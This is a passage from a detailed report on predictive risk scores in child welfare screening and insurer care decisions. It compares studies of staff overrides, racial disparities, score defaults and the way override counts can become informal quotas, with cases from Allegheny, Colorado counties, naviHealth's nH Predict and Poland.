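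| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Staff, with the score | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The first paper reported gaps of 20 and 9 points. In April 2022, shortly before the researchers were due to present it, county employees told them that the county's own analysts used different data. The researchers' version had errors in children's ID numbers and lacked the county's marker for families who already had an open case, for whom staff had no screening decision to make. The county sent a new file, and the researchers reran everything. The revised analysis also left out referrals that came only from truancy court. Together, these changes cut the number of entries from 51,750 to 35,697, counting each child once per referral.

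The gap between the two sets of decisions hardly changed in the revised data, but the threshold of 15 would have screened in about 27% more Black and White children than staff did, up from 7% in the original data. Some of the 17.9-point gap could therefore be due to the threshold leading to more investigations. The increase also makes the call screener's prediction of a need for "at least 50% more" caseworkers seem less inaccurate.

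The 2022 version of the faulty-score study avoids this problem by keeping the number of investigations the same. The gap between referrals involving at least one Black child and all others was 15 points under the displayed scores alone and nine points under staff decisions, so staff seem to have narrowed it.

Most of the staff who discussed this with the researchers had not set out to do so. As GroupLens explains, they thought the score was often too high for families with long records, and they used those records to understand the situation instead of counting each one against the family. But some consciously allowed for bias in who gets reported. One call screener was handling a referral about a White 15-year-old who needed nine root canals and hadn't seen a dentist in five years. The screener believed the dentist had failed to report the family because the boy was White.

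A narrower gap does not prove that staff made better decisions. If poverty or other hardships put more Black children in danger, some difference in investigation rates would be justified, and removing it would leave children without help. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate justified differences from unjustified ones. Their results also don't mean that introducing the score widened the gap. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that disparities fell after Allegheny adopted it, and *Better Together?* found that access to a tool reduced them among low-scoring children.

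A manager who compared decisions by displayed score might also have accused staff of a racial bias that came from the software's faulty scores. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found that, at the same displayed score, staff were 3.5 percentage points more likely to screen in a referral involving a Black child. But the displayed scores were too high more often for White children than for Black children. After the researchers adjusted for these errors, the difference fell to 0.2 percentage points.

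### Reasons to doubt staff judgment

Staff often disagree with each other, so they can't all be right. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found that, at every displayed score, senior screeners' referrals were more likely to lead to an investigation than junior screeners'. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for the allegations, the people involved and the supervisor. They estimated it at about ten percentage points for a score of 1 and four for a score of 20.

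Supervisors said they sometimes gave harder referrals to experienced screeners, which may explain some of the differences between screeners. If it doesn't explain all of them, a family's chance of being investigated depended partly on which screener took the call. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that research generally finds experts' judgments are not very consistent. A model at least gives the same score to the same records, as long as its software works.

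Staff may also have been poor at picking out the children most likely to enter foster care. Before the tool was introduced, they screened in 65% of the referrals that the flag would have covered and 61% of the rest, according to the 2022 version of the faulty-score study. The 2020 version's figures imply a wider difference, but in both versions staff screened out many referrals that the model would have ranked among the riskiest. Decades of research in other fields have found that statistical models often predict outcomes better than experts do.

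Cheng and colleagues tried to compare the accuracy of staff and the score directly. They counted a decision to investigate as correct if the child was removed from home within two years or referred again within two months, and a decision to close as correct if neither happened. By this measure, the score alone would have been correct for 51.0% of children, while staff were correct for 46.5%.

The score's small apparent advantage disappeared in the revised data, where Stapleton and colleagues found that the score would have been right 48.4% of the time and staff 50.4%. They withdrew their earlier interpretation and concluded that the analysis could not show which was more accurate. A result that reverses after data cleaning is a weak basis for telling supervisors to override the score more or less often. Both rates are also suspiciously close to a coin toss, probably in large part because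 of how the researchers had to define a correct decision.

### Why removals are a poor measure of who was right

Whether a child is removed from home depends partly on whether the agency gets involved, as one call screener objected. If a supervisor closes a referral and nobody calls again, the child will probably stay at home even if the home is dangerous, and the supervisor will appear to have been right.

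An investigation can also prevent a removal. A caseworker may persuade a violent relative to leave or arrange drug treatment for a parent, so that the child can safely stay. The file will then show an investigation without a removal, just as it would if the investigation had been unnecessary.

Staff may also disagree with the score because they assess a child's current situation, while the model predicts whether the child will be removed from home. Call screeners told Cheng and colleagues that they ask callers whether there is food in the refrigerator, whether the children have sheets on their beds, and whether the parents have problems with drugs or violence. A child with nothing to eat needs help this week, even if a judge would never order a removal. Some children also enter foster care for reasons other than abuse. One call screener described teenagers who fight with their parents and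 refuse to go home, so a court has to find them somewhere to live.

An invented example shows how badly removals can mislead. Suppose staff and the score disagree about 200 children. Where they agree, they are right or wrong together, so those referrals can't show which is better. Staff investigate 100 children with low scores and close the referrals of 100 children with high scores. Sixty of the low-scoring children need help, as do 20 of the high-scoring children. Staff are therefore right about 60 children in the first group and 80 in the second, or 140 in all, while the score is right about the other 60.

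Caseworkers visit the 60 low-scoring children who need help. They make 50 safe at home, and a judge removes the other ten. Among the high-scoring children whom nobody visited, 20 needed help. Someone later calls again about ten of those 20, and a judge removes them. Another five children did not need help at the time of the first call but enter foster care within two years for unrelated reasons.

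| Disagreement | Staff really right | Children removed | Staff right, judged by removals | Score right, judged by removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 low scores, staff investigate | 60 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| 100 high scores, staff close | 80 | 15 | 85 | 15 |
| Total | 140 | 25 | 95 | 105 |

An analyst who judged by removals would conclude that the score was slightly better, although staff were right more than twice as often. Most of the error comes from the 50 children whom caseworkers made safe at home, because the analyst would count each of them as a needless investigation and so as a case the score got right.

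Counting removals can also make staff look more accurate than they are. Suppose that 60 of the 100 high-scoring children, rather than 20, needed help, but nobody called again about most of them and only 15 entered foster care. The second row would still show 15 removals, so staff would appear to have been right about 85 of these children when they had been right about only 40. A manager looking at the files could not tell a group of sensible overrides from a group of dangerous ones.

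Counting repeat referrals, as Cheng and colleagues did, identifies some of the children whom the hotline wrongly turned away. But the count also includes calls prompted by feuds between parents, and a second call may have nothing to do with the first. One supervisor gave the example of a mother reported first for smoking on the porch near her newborn and later for beating her ten-year-old. Turning away the first report could have been right even though the second was serious.

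Hospital records are better in one respect, because hospitals treat injured children whether or not the hotline sent anyone to the home. Children with higher scores are hospitalized for injuries more often, which is decent evidence that the score measures something real. But a caseworker's visit can prevent both injuries and removals, and much of the neglect that worries call screeners never puts a child in the hospital.

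A more direct check would be to do field screens for a random sample of the high-scoring referrals that supervisors wanted to close. Someone would briefly visit each child and record whether the supervisor had missed a danger. To keep the comparison fair, the visitor should know neither the score nor the supervisor's decision. Even a modest sample would give better evidence about overrides than thousands of removal records, but some families would get a visit that the supervisor had good reason to think they didn't need.

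## Comparing results where the score is advice and where it is the default

In the Colorado counties that researchers have studied, a high risk score is advice, and a screening team that disagrees can close the referral. Allegheny County uses a similar score, but there a high score sets the default decision. As expected, decisions follow high scores more closely in Allegheny. It is much less clear which arrangement is better for children. The best evidence that a score protects them comes from a county where it was only advice.

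### Douglas County's screening teams

Caseworkers in Douglas County rarely changed their minds after seeing a score. Eiermann and colleagues could transcribe 41 of the 52 team meetings they had on video. In those 41 meetings, which covered 207 referrals, they found only two decisions that a high score had changed.

One was a report of physical abuse that lacked crucial details. The team had decided to close it, but after they saw a score of 16, a caseworker who was still "on the fence" about the child's cuts urged the others to reconsider, because nobody could rule out abuse. The other was an allegation of sexual abuse involving a child who already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker felt uncomfortable about closing the new referral, and the team asked the colleagues handling the earlier one to combine the two. In both discussions, the team seems to have taken a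 doubt more seriously because of the score, which is a good use of advice.

The other discussions were less encouraging. When a score matched the team's view, members said it made sense and moved on, and the researchers never saw anyone question such a score. Teams mostly ignored scores in the middle of the range. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". When a score surprised a team, members looked for reasons it was wrong. They said it relied too much on old history, gave too much weight to a parent's drinking, or didn't account for a social worker already helping the family.

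Some of these reasons were good, since the model didn't take the new report into account. But teams that examine a score only when they disagree with it will usually find something wrong with it. Caseworkers also expected parents' criminal records to raise scores. Douglas County's model didn't use those records, so caseworkers could have dismissed a high score for a reason that had nothing to do with it.

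Eiermann and colleagues found no significant link between scores and decisions across the transcripts, but their estimate is imprecise. At the usual 95% level, it is consistent with a ten-point higher score cutting the odds of an investigation by more than half or raising them by almost 80%. The count of two changed decisions in 207 referrals also understates the score's influence, because the county randomly chose which teams could see the score, and some of those referrals went to teams that couldn't.

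In one meeting, the caseworkers worried that a supervisor would reverse their decision to close a referral "because of the score". So staff can feel pressure to follow a score even where it is only advice. But this was a single discussion, and Eiermann and colleagues note that they might have seen more deference if caseworkers had expected routine pushback from supervisors. Some of Allegheny's staff described roughly that kind of pushback.

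The teams knew researchers were filming them, which may have made them more careful to justify their decisions. The recordings also date from soon after the county introduced the tool, before the teams had time to form habits.

### The Douglas County trial

The recorded meetings were part of a larger randomized trial, published in 2025 as *Algorithms and Decision-Making* by Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman, who all also worked on the transcript study. Eiermann and colleagues summarize the trial as finding that teams that could see the score were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk referrals and no less likely to screen out low-risk ones. They suggest that caseworkers were more afraid of missing a child at risk than of ordering a needless investigation. If so, even a score used only as advice can push mostly toward investigation, because teams act on high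 scores more readily than on low ones.

The trial could not show whether access to the score made children safer. *Better Together?*, which describes the trial briefly, attributes this to disruption from the pandemic and to how the trial assigned the score. The trial randomly chose which teams had access on a given day, so a family reported twice might face a team with the score the first time and a team without it the second. Many families are reported again, so the longer the trial ran, the harder it became to find families whom the score had never affected.

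### Morning teams and afternoon teams

A large county in the western United States introduced a similar score in December 2021, but because of a limitation in its case management software, only the morning screening teams could display it. This accident created something close to an experiment, which Haim and Vaithianathan used to study the score's effect. Their data run from October 2020 to September 2023 and contain about 130,000 entries, counting each child once per referral.

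Each team had an hour to discuss up to four referrals. The team could close a referral, order a formal investigation, or choose a less intrusive assessment that does not end in a formal finding. The county told team leaders to treat the score as one more piece of information and otherwise deliberate as before.

Haim and Vaithianathan report modest effects. Access to the score led teams to screen in fewer low-risk referrals and to send more of those they accepted to the less intrusive track. It did not lead them to screen in more high-risk referrals. The effects were strongest in the first months and then faded, although teams seemed to consult the score more often over time. Staff may have learned to anticipate the score, or they may have looked at it without changing their decisions.

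The paper's text, tables and stated limitations do not fully agree, so even these modest findings need caution. The methods section describes a difference-in-differences design, which compares the gap between morning and afternoon teams before and after the score was introduced. This comparison would cancel out any lasting difference between the teams. But according to the limitations section, unreliable timestamps made such a design impossible, because the researchers could not separate morning from afternoon meetings across the whole period.

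That matters because, after the tool arrived, morning teams screened in 48% of children and afternoon teams 37%, although the children's average scores were about the same. Taken at face value, this gap suggests that the score increased investigations, but the paper's main models suggest a small decrease or no effect.

The direction of some other effects is unclear too. The abstract reports fewer screen-ins among low-risk referrals, but a sentence in the results attributes the overall effect to more screen-ins in that group. One table links use of the tool to fewer repeat referrals within two years, but another shows repeat referrals for 56% of children when teams used the tool and 51% when they did not. The score seems to have changed decisions only a little, and the paper does not seem reliable on the direction of the change.

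### When the score turns red

This county's software also displayed each score with a color, from green to red, and a label, from "very low" to "very high". The county had not said what a team should do about a red score. Haim and Vaithianathan suspected that staff might treat the color as a recommendation anyway, so they compared referrals just below and just above each boundary between categories, which had nearly the same predicted risk but different colors.

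Crossing from orange to red raised screen-ins and formal investigations. If the result is sound, some families were investigated because of how the screen displayed their score. That would fit Albright's finding that a recommendation changed Kentucky judges' decisions even when it gave them no new information about the defendant.

The evidence is thin, however. Haim and Vaithianathan tested four boundaries and found no effect at most of them. Moving up from "very low" to "low" risk reduced screen-ins, which makes little sense. With several boundaries and two outcomes, one or two odd results could easily arise by chance. Still, an agency that wants its score to be purely advisory has little reason not to display it in a neutral color.

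### The dilemma of unenforced advice

Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that agencies face a dilemma. A score may have very little effect if staff are free to ignore it, so an agency that wants it to influence decisions may have to write it into a rule, which leaves staff less room for judgment. They suggest that agencies consider making investigation the default for every referral in the two highest risk categories, unless the screening team gives reasons for closing it.

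This is close to Allegheny's high-risk protocol but would apply more widely. In the county studied, the two highest categories held about a third of the children. Teams would have to justify many more disagreements in writing, and managers would have to review them.

Haim and Vaithianathan worry less about screeners blindly following the score in this county because a group discusses every referral. Douglas County's meetings support this view, since caseworkers there readily disputed the score. But the score was only advice in those meetings. A group that had to record its reasons for disagreeing, and expected a supervisor to challenge them, might dispute the score less.

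The case for enforcing the score also depends on it being better than staff judgment. Haim and Vaithianathan found that the score predicted removals from home more accurately than screening decisions did, but removals are a poor guide to which referrals needed an investigation. They also acknowledge that the score ignores the current allegation, so it can't by itself provide a legal basis for an investigation.

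There is a further problem with the dilemma. It assumes that if decisions don't follow the score more closely, the score has achieved nothing.

### Fewer injuries without closer agreement

The trial in *Better Together?* suggests that this assumption is wrong. Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran it in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022, with 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. Screening teams could see the score only for a randomly chosen group of households. A household that was reported again stayed in the same group, which avoided the main weakness of the Douglas County trial.

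Managers encouraged the teams to look at the score, but ignoring it had no professional consequences. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the discussions where it was available. The training included examples of when to disagree with the score. For instance, a child with a long history might have a high score, but the team should not order an investigation if the new allegation did not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect. The truant teenager in Allegheny might well have been such a case.

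Grimon and Mills measured harm using statewide hospital records, which avoids many of the problems with counting removals. Children whose teams could see the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving injuries, or about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. If the score had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear about 7% of the time, which is narrowly above the usual 5% cutoff.

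An index combining six kinds of hospital visits that can indicate maltreatment also fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which just met the standard. For comparison, children whom the county removed from home during the trial averaged 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than other children. The researchers had chosen the six measures before the trial, but not how to combine them.

The most striking result is that access to the score reduced a child's chance of having a hospital record among the worst 1% from about 1.5% to 0.6%. If the two groups were about the same size, that is about 35 children in the worst 1% without the score and 15 with it. Grimon and Mills had not planned this comparison in advance, and a few families could change the result substantially.

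Investigations did not become more common, either overall or among high-scoring children. A high score made little difference to a child's chance of being investigated, whether or not the team could see it. Callers' current concerns mattered more, and the agency had already investigated 30% of the children with the top score within the past year, so another visit might have added little. But teams that could see the score investigated more of the children who were coming to harm and fewer of those in better health.

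A possible explanation comes from the notes on team discussions. When the score was available, teams talked more about family structure and recent changes in a family's circumstances, which the score did not capture well. Grimon and Mills think the score reduced the effort of piecing together a family's history, so teams could give more attention to the new allegation. The benefits were concentrated in complicated referrals, including those where staff had expressed uncertainty.

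A manager who judged this tool by how often staff agreed with it would have thought it useless. If the hospital results are right, that manager might have abandoned a tool that protected children, or made it less effective by demanding that staff agree with it more often.

Grimon and Mills also simulated two stricter rules, one in which the score alone decided and one in which a score above a threshold required an investigation. They concluded that teams free to disagree with the score probably did better. This is the most direct evidence against copying Allegheny's default, but the county they studied never tried either rule.

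The evidence on racial disparities is weaker. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others, and the gap nearly vanished when teams had the score. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23. An earlier version of the paper also reported a highly significant reduction in health disparities, but that significance depended on a software error. The estimated reductions are still large but not statistically distinguishable from zero.

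The county was mostly White and richer than average, and it investigated only about 30% of referrals. A hotline in a poorer or more diverse place might get different results.

A newer trial shows that advice can also change decisions about the children at highest risk. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial in Northampton County, covering 4,752 child referrals over 14 months, in which supervisors received a score alongside the usual records. Children with the highest predicted risk became more likely to enter foster care or receive services, while little changed for those at lower risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell. These results weaken the claim that staff will ignore a score unless a rule forces them to act on it. They may not carry over to a hotline, though, because these supervisors were deciding which child protection investigations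 needed closer scrutiny.

### Allegheny's results after the default

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, evaluated Allegheny's tool under a contract with the county. Counting only referrals that staff could choose to close, they compared about 34,000 children referred between December 2016 and May 2018 with about 31,000 referred before the county began using the tool.

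An investigation counted as accurate if the agency took further action or someone reported the child again within 60 days. By this measure, accuracy rose when the county introduced the tool and then partly fell back. The share of children screened in had been declining before the tool was introduced, and the decline then stopped.

Decisions to close referrals may have become slightly less accurate, in that more of the children were referred to the hotline again within 60 days. Most of the change was among children aged four to six. The county had just stopped requiring a home visit before closing referrals involving children of that age, so the tool may not have contributed to the change. The evaluation measured the combined effect of the tool and the accompanying policy changes.

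The measure of accuracy also has a weakness. If a caseworker found nothing wrong but an angry relative called again a month later, the evaluation counted the original investigation as correct. The county had already stopped predicting repeat referrals because of doubts about what they mean, as its Department of Human Services explains in a 2024 review, *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*.

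The county also hoped for more consistent decisions. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found no significant change in consistency among the 11 call screeners who had handled enough referrals both before and after the launch. With so few screeners, the evaluation could easily have missed a real improvement.

The clearest change was among high-scoring children, whose screen-in rate rose from 51% to 82% in the same researchers' 2023 comparison. No Colorado study shows a similar change. The figures show that more high-scoring children were investigated, but not how many of the extra investigations the supervisors thought worthwhile or how many helped a child.

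The county's 2024 review does not settle this either, because it adds no new evaluation of the default.

### The racial gap in Allegheny

Rittenhouse and colleagues provide the best case for making the score the default. They examined nearly 80,000 discretionary referrals made between 2010 and September 2019. Before the county introduced the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to screen in a referral involving a Black child than one involving only White children. The gap narrowed by 3.3 points afterward.

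Most of the change occurred among referrals scoring 18 to 20, where the gap narrowed by about six points from a little over nine. This was mainly because staff began to screen in more White families. Rittenhouse and colleagues also found that screeners varied less in how differently they treated Black and White families. They conclude that the high-risk protocol reduced the role of human bias.

The gap in removals also shrank. Before the tool, referrals involving a Black child were more likely to end in a removal within three months. After it was introduced, this difference fell by 1.7 percentage points, about half. To account for other changes in the county, the researchers compared these referrals with reports of abuse, which the county must investigate whatever the score. The result is suggestive, since it is statistically significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5% level.

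It is unclear how much credit the default deserves. The overall gap in screen-ins narrowed sharply at first but widened again in later years, although the improvement among high-scoring referrals lasted. Rittenhouse and colleagues say the software fault affected only a small fraction of referrals, but according to the longer version of the faulty-score study, most of the flags that should have appeared were missing. If that count is right, the default can't fully explain an improvement that began in 2016. The longer version also found no change in disparities when the county adopted the tool.

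### How staff and score can both narrow the gap

Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions of staff who had the score with those of a hypothetical hotline run by the score alone, and found that the racial gap was smaller when staff decided. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared the same decisions with those of staff who had no score, and found that the gap narrowed after the county gave staff the score. The two findings are compatible because the comparisons are different.

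An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a hotline receives 100 referrals involving Black children, 50 of them with high scores, and 100 involving White children, 30 of them with high scores. If the hotline investigated every high-scoring referral and no others, it would investigate 50 referrals involving Black children and 30 involving White children.

In this example, 50 of 100 Black families and 30 of 100 White families would have high scores. Before the score existed, staff investigated 60% of these Black families, 40% of these White families, and 40% of all the others. They therefore investigated 50 Black families (30 + 20) and 40 White families (12 + 28). Making the score the default raises the rate for high-scoring families of both races to 70% and changes nothing else, so staff then investigate 55 Black families (35 + 20) and 49 White families (21 + 28).

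| Who decides | Black families investigated | White families investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score alone | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Staff without the score | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Staff with the score and a default | 55 | 49 | 6 |

The gap between Black and White families is 20 for the score alone, 10 for staff, and 6 when the score is the default and staff can override it. The default narrows the staff's gap because it adds nine White families and only five Black ones, as staff had been more willing to overlook high-scoring White families.

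No Black family in the example avoids an investigation, so the result is an improvement only if the extra visits help. In Allegheny's real data, Rittenhouse and colleagues found that investigations not leading to a removal within six months became more common among high-scoring referrals and less common among the rest.

They argue that the trade was probably worth it, because staff missed fewer children. The share of referrals that staff closed but that led to a removal within six months fell from 1.5% to 1.2% for White families, and from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black families. But screening in a referral takes it out of this count, even if a judge would have removed the child either way. The figures show that more of these children got an early visit, which has some value, but not that the visit made them safer.

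### Who built the tools and who studied them

Several of these studies involve people who built the tools. Vaithianathan and her research center developed the scores used in Allegheny, Douglas County and the Grimon and Mills trial, and she is an author of two of the studies.

| Study | Force of a high score | Main change in decisions | Authors' part in building the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiermann and colleagues | Advice | Two decisions changed | None |
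| Haim and Vaithianathan | Advice, with colors | Small, direction uncertain | Vaithianathan has built similar tools |
| *Better Together?* | Advice | Same number of investigations, different children | None, but the tool's developers ran the scoring |
| Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince | Default | Decline in screen-ins stopped | None, hired as evaluators |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Default | Smaller racial gap, mostly at high scores | Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built Allegheny's tool |

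Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclose that they still work with Allegheny County on other projects and have interests in a data analytics company. An agency deciding whether to adopt a default should therefore give extra weight to results from people with no stake in the tool. So far, no independent group has reproduced the finding that the default narrowed the racial gap. These ties don't make the findings wrong, and Haim and Vaithianathan reported disappointing effects. People who know a tool well can also notice problems outsiders miss.

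### What no trial has varied

The counties differ in more than the default. Colorado's teams discuss a referral together, while in Allegheny a single supervisor makes the final decision, often in half the time. The counties also serve different families and use different records in their models. If Douglas County adopted Allegheny's rule, its teams might agree with high scores more often than they do now, but less often than Allegheny's supervisors do.

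Comparing Allegheny with its own past removes only some of these differences, because the county introduced the score, the default, the written explanations and the promise to review overrides at about the same time. When staff later screened in more high-scoring children, some supervisors may have learned something from the score, while others may have accepted the default without much thought or feared the next meeting about overrides. The evaluations count all three as effects of the tool.

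None of the trials varied management pressure. Grimon and Mills randomly withheld the score, but the same managers supervised both groups and nobody punished disagreement in either. The Douglas County and Northampton trials also varied access to the score. These trials can help an agency decide whether to show its staff a score, but they provide almost no evidence about how closely to monitor its use.

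A trial to measure this pressure would give every supervisor the same score and the same default. Supervisors would record their own view of each referral before seeing the score. In randomly chosen months, managers would promise to leave overrides out of the monthly review, except where a child had come to harm. If supervisors overrode more high scores in those months on referrals they had already judged safe, the difference would measure the pressure. Brief visits to a random sample of the closed referrals would show whether the children were safe. Without such a trial, we can't tell whether pressure accounts for most of Allegheny's rise from 51% to 82% or very little of it.

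## Tracking overrides without creating a quota

Hotline managers have good reasons to count overrides. If the number doubled in a week, the model might have lost access to a database, or a new supervisor might have misread the rule. If one supervisor overrode half of the flagged referrals and a colleague overrode a tenth, a family's chance of a visit would depend on who was on shift. When a child is harmed after an override, people will ask how often the hotline closes flagged referrals.

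Counting overrides becomes a problem when managers judge staff by the count, because staff can lower it without making better decisions. A measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it, which economists call Goodhart's law.

### How a count becomes a limit

Staff can come to believe in a limit on overrides that nobody has set. If a manager presents the override rate each month and asks about it only when it has gone up, supervisors will reasonably conclude after a few meetings that lower is better, and some will try to guess what rate would end the questions. Allegheny's monthly meetings seem to have left staff with roughly this impression.

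Many of the questions about override rates will be about chance variation. Suppose a supervisor handles 25 flagged referrals a month and applies the same standard throughout, overriding 30% on average. In about four months out of five, the number of overrides will fall between 5 and 10, a rate of 20% to 40%. A manager who demands an explanation for a 40% month will often be asking about random variation, and the supervisor will learn only to override less next time. Quarterly figures, shown with the range expected from chance, would prevent some of these conversations.

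An invented example shows what a limit can do. Of 100 high-scoring referrals, staff would override 40 if left alone. They would be right about 32 of these and wrong about the other eight, where the child needs a visit. Then staff come to believe that managers will accept no more than 20 overrides, so they screen in 20 referrals they would have closed. The effect depends on which ones they choose:

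| What staff do | Overrides | Errors avoided | Needless investigations added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override freely | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Give up their weakest 20 overrides | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Give up 20 at random | 20 | About 4 | About 16 |
| Give up 20 sound overrides | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The override rate falls to 20% in each of the last three rows, so a manager who sees only the rate can't tell them apart.

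Staff would probably do better than chance at picking out their weakest overrides, but a supervisor might also give up those that are hardest to justify in a text box, such as overrides that rest on a caller's tone of voice. If the supervisor thinks the limit applies by the month, a family reported on the 28th may get an investigation that it would have avoided if reported on the 3rd.

There is still a reasonable argument for a limit. Giving up half the overrides at random reaches four children who needed help and adds 16 needless investigations. A manager who thinks that missing a child is more than four times as bad as a needless investigation would accept that trade-off. But the argument depends on knowing that staff are wrong about eight overrides in 40. If they were wrong about only two, giving up half at random would avoid one error and add 19 needless investigations, and the override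 rate would still be 20%. A manager who did know which overrides were wrong could discuss those with staff, which seems better than capping the total.

### A written target at an insurer

NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the largest US health insurer, UnitedHealth Group, reportedly set a written target for agreement with its algorithm. The company manages care for patients who move from a hospital to a nursing home. Many of them have Medicare Advantage, a privately run version of the public insurance for older Americans. The algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how long each patient will need to stay by comparing them with a database of six million others.

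Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, obtained internal documents containing performance goals for naviHealth's case managers. In 2022 the goal was to keep patients' stays within 3% of the length the algorithm predicted, and in 2023 the margin fell to less than 1%.

The company calculated the difference across all of a case manager's patients, so a short stay could offset a long one. If the algorithm allotted ten patients 100 days in total, they could stay 101. One case manager had 27 patients, and the algorithm predicted 17 days for one of them. If all 27 had the same prediction, the total would be 459 days, and 1% of that is less than five days. One patient who caught pneumonia and stayed an extra week would exceed the allowance for the whole group.

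The 2023 goal also included short stays, such as when a patient soon had to return to the hospital. By the same arithmetic, if a patient relapsed after two of 17 predicted days, the case manager would have 15 days to use for other patients. This performance measure is hard to defend because it improves when a patient gets sicker.

Former case managers told Ross and Herman that they could be disciplined or fired for missing the target, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late. According to a training document, if a nurse said a patient was unsafe to leave, case managers were to point out that the prediction came from similar patients and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" The question is reasonable, since a sound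 override should answer it, but case managers who had a good answer still had to account for the extra days.

UnitedHealth said it was "false" that naviHealth used the tool, or gave employees incentives to use it, to deny care. A naviHealth spokesperson did not dispute that the 1% target existed, but said it was one of several measures and did not apply to the care of any individual patient. If a case manager missed the target, supervisors would look more closely at the reasons.

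The company also emphasizes that physicians decide whether to deny care. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that care coordinators, the roughly 2,000 staff who work directly with patients and nursing homes, may approve care but not deny it. If they can't establish that care is necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who are physicians.

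This is a real safeguard, and it resembles Allegheny's rule that only a supervisor can make the final screening decision. But a target can affect patients even if physicians keep their authority, because it gives coordinators a reason to approve fewer extra days themselves. The safeguard also depends on physicians reading the file. Ross and Herman report that when staff complained in 2021 about a physician who kept rejecting their recommendations, a supervisor told them the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told the reporters that the company was unaware of this complaint and that it trains physicians to read every document.

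NaviHealth differs from a hotline because UnitedHealth saves money when a patient leaves early, while a county has no similar financial gain from an extra investigation. The evidence about discipline also comes from a few former employees, and only Lynch gave her name. Still, the written goals show that an organization can call an algorithm a guide while measuring staff by how closely they match it.

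### The lawsuit in 2026

*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, from Becker's, reports that the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth in 2023. They want to represent everyone the company denied benefits because of nH Predict. A judge rejected several of their claims because federal Medicare law takes precedence, but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Those two claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions.

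In March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to produce records, going back to November 2017, of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the naviHealth coordinators and medical directors who recommend care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth had objected. The court found the records "directly relevant" for those staff but declined to order them for every naviHealth employee. The records could help settle the dispute between the company and its former case managers about whether missing the target had consequences.

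Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask for class-action status and expected the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. These dates may have changed. On September 1, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs another month to submit expert evidence and told both sides to propose changes to the other deadlines.

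At the same hearing, the court let UnitedHealth amend its answer. In its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), UnitedHealth Group had asked to add the filed rate doctrine, a defense that limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed three days later, the company denies the main allegations and argues that a class action would be inappropriate. At that point, no court had decided whether the algorithm had replaced physicians' judgment.

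### Few overrides without a known target

Override rates can be very low even without a target. In 2014 Poland's job centers began using a computer-scored interview to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could receive. Clerks could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group that studied the system, reported that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. The government abandoned the profiling in 2019, after the constitutional court ruled against part of it.

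On its own, the Polish figure could mean that the computer sorted people well. It could equally mean that clerks had no time to question the profile or feared getting into trouble for changing it. A hotline manager who saw overrides fall to 1% would face the same uncertainty, and should probably be more worried than pleased, because even a good model is wrong about more than 1% of families.

### Changing the inputs instead

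Staff who believe overrides are limited can also keep referrals out of the count by changing what they enter. In the invented example, suppose call screeners adjust their entries so that 25 of the 40 referrals they want to close score below the threshold. The protocol then flags 75 referrals instead of 100, and staff override 15 of them. The override rate is 20%, as the managers wanted, but the hotline has closed the same 40 referrals as before. The county's records are also less accurate, and the next person to take a call about those families will rely on them.

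Child welfare workers elsewhere have altered inputs for other reasons. In a 2021 study of an agency, Devansh Saxena and colleagues described caseworkers who raised a child's scores on a needs assessment so that foster parents would receive enough money to look after the child. The agency used the same scores to set foster payments. Kawakami and colleagues cite this study as evidence that manipulation is a real concern. Tying payments to the assessment made it an unreliable measure of the child's needs, and an override count becomes unreliable in a similar way when someone's reputation depends on it.

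In *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, Saxena and Guha (2023) report on a two-year ethnography of a child welfare agency. They found that caseworkers had to do extra "repair work" when algorithms disrupted decisions and office procedures, although they were already short of time and under pressure from the organization. Some changes to inputs may therefore be attempts to make a bad process work, and an agency that only punishes those changes will not fix the process.

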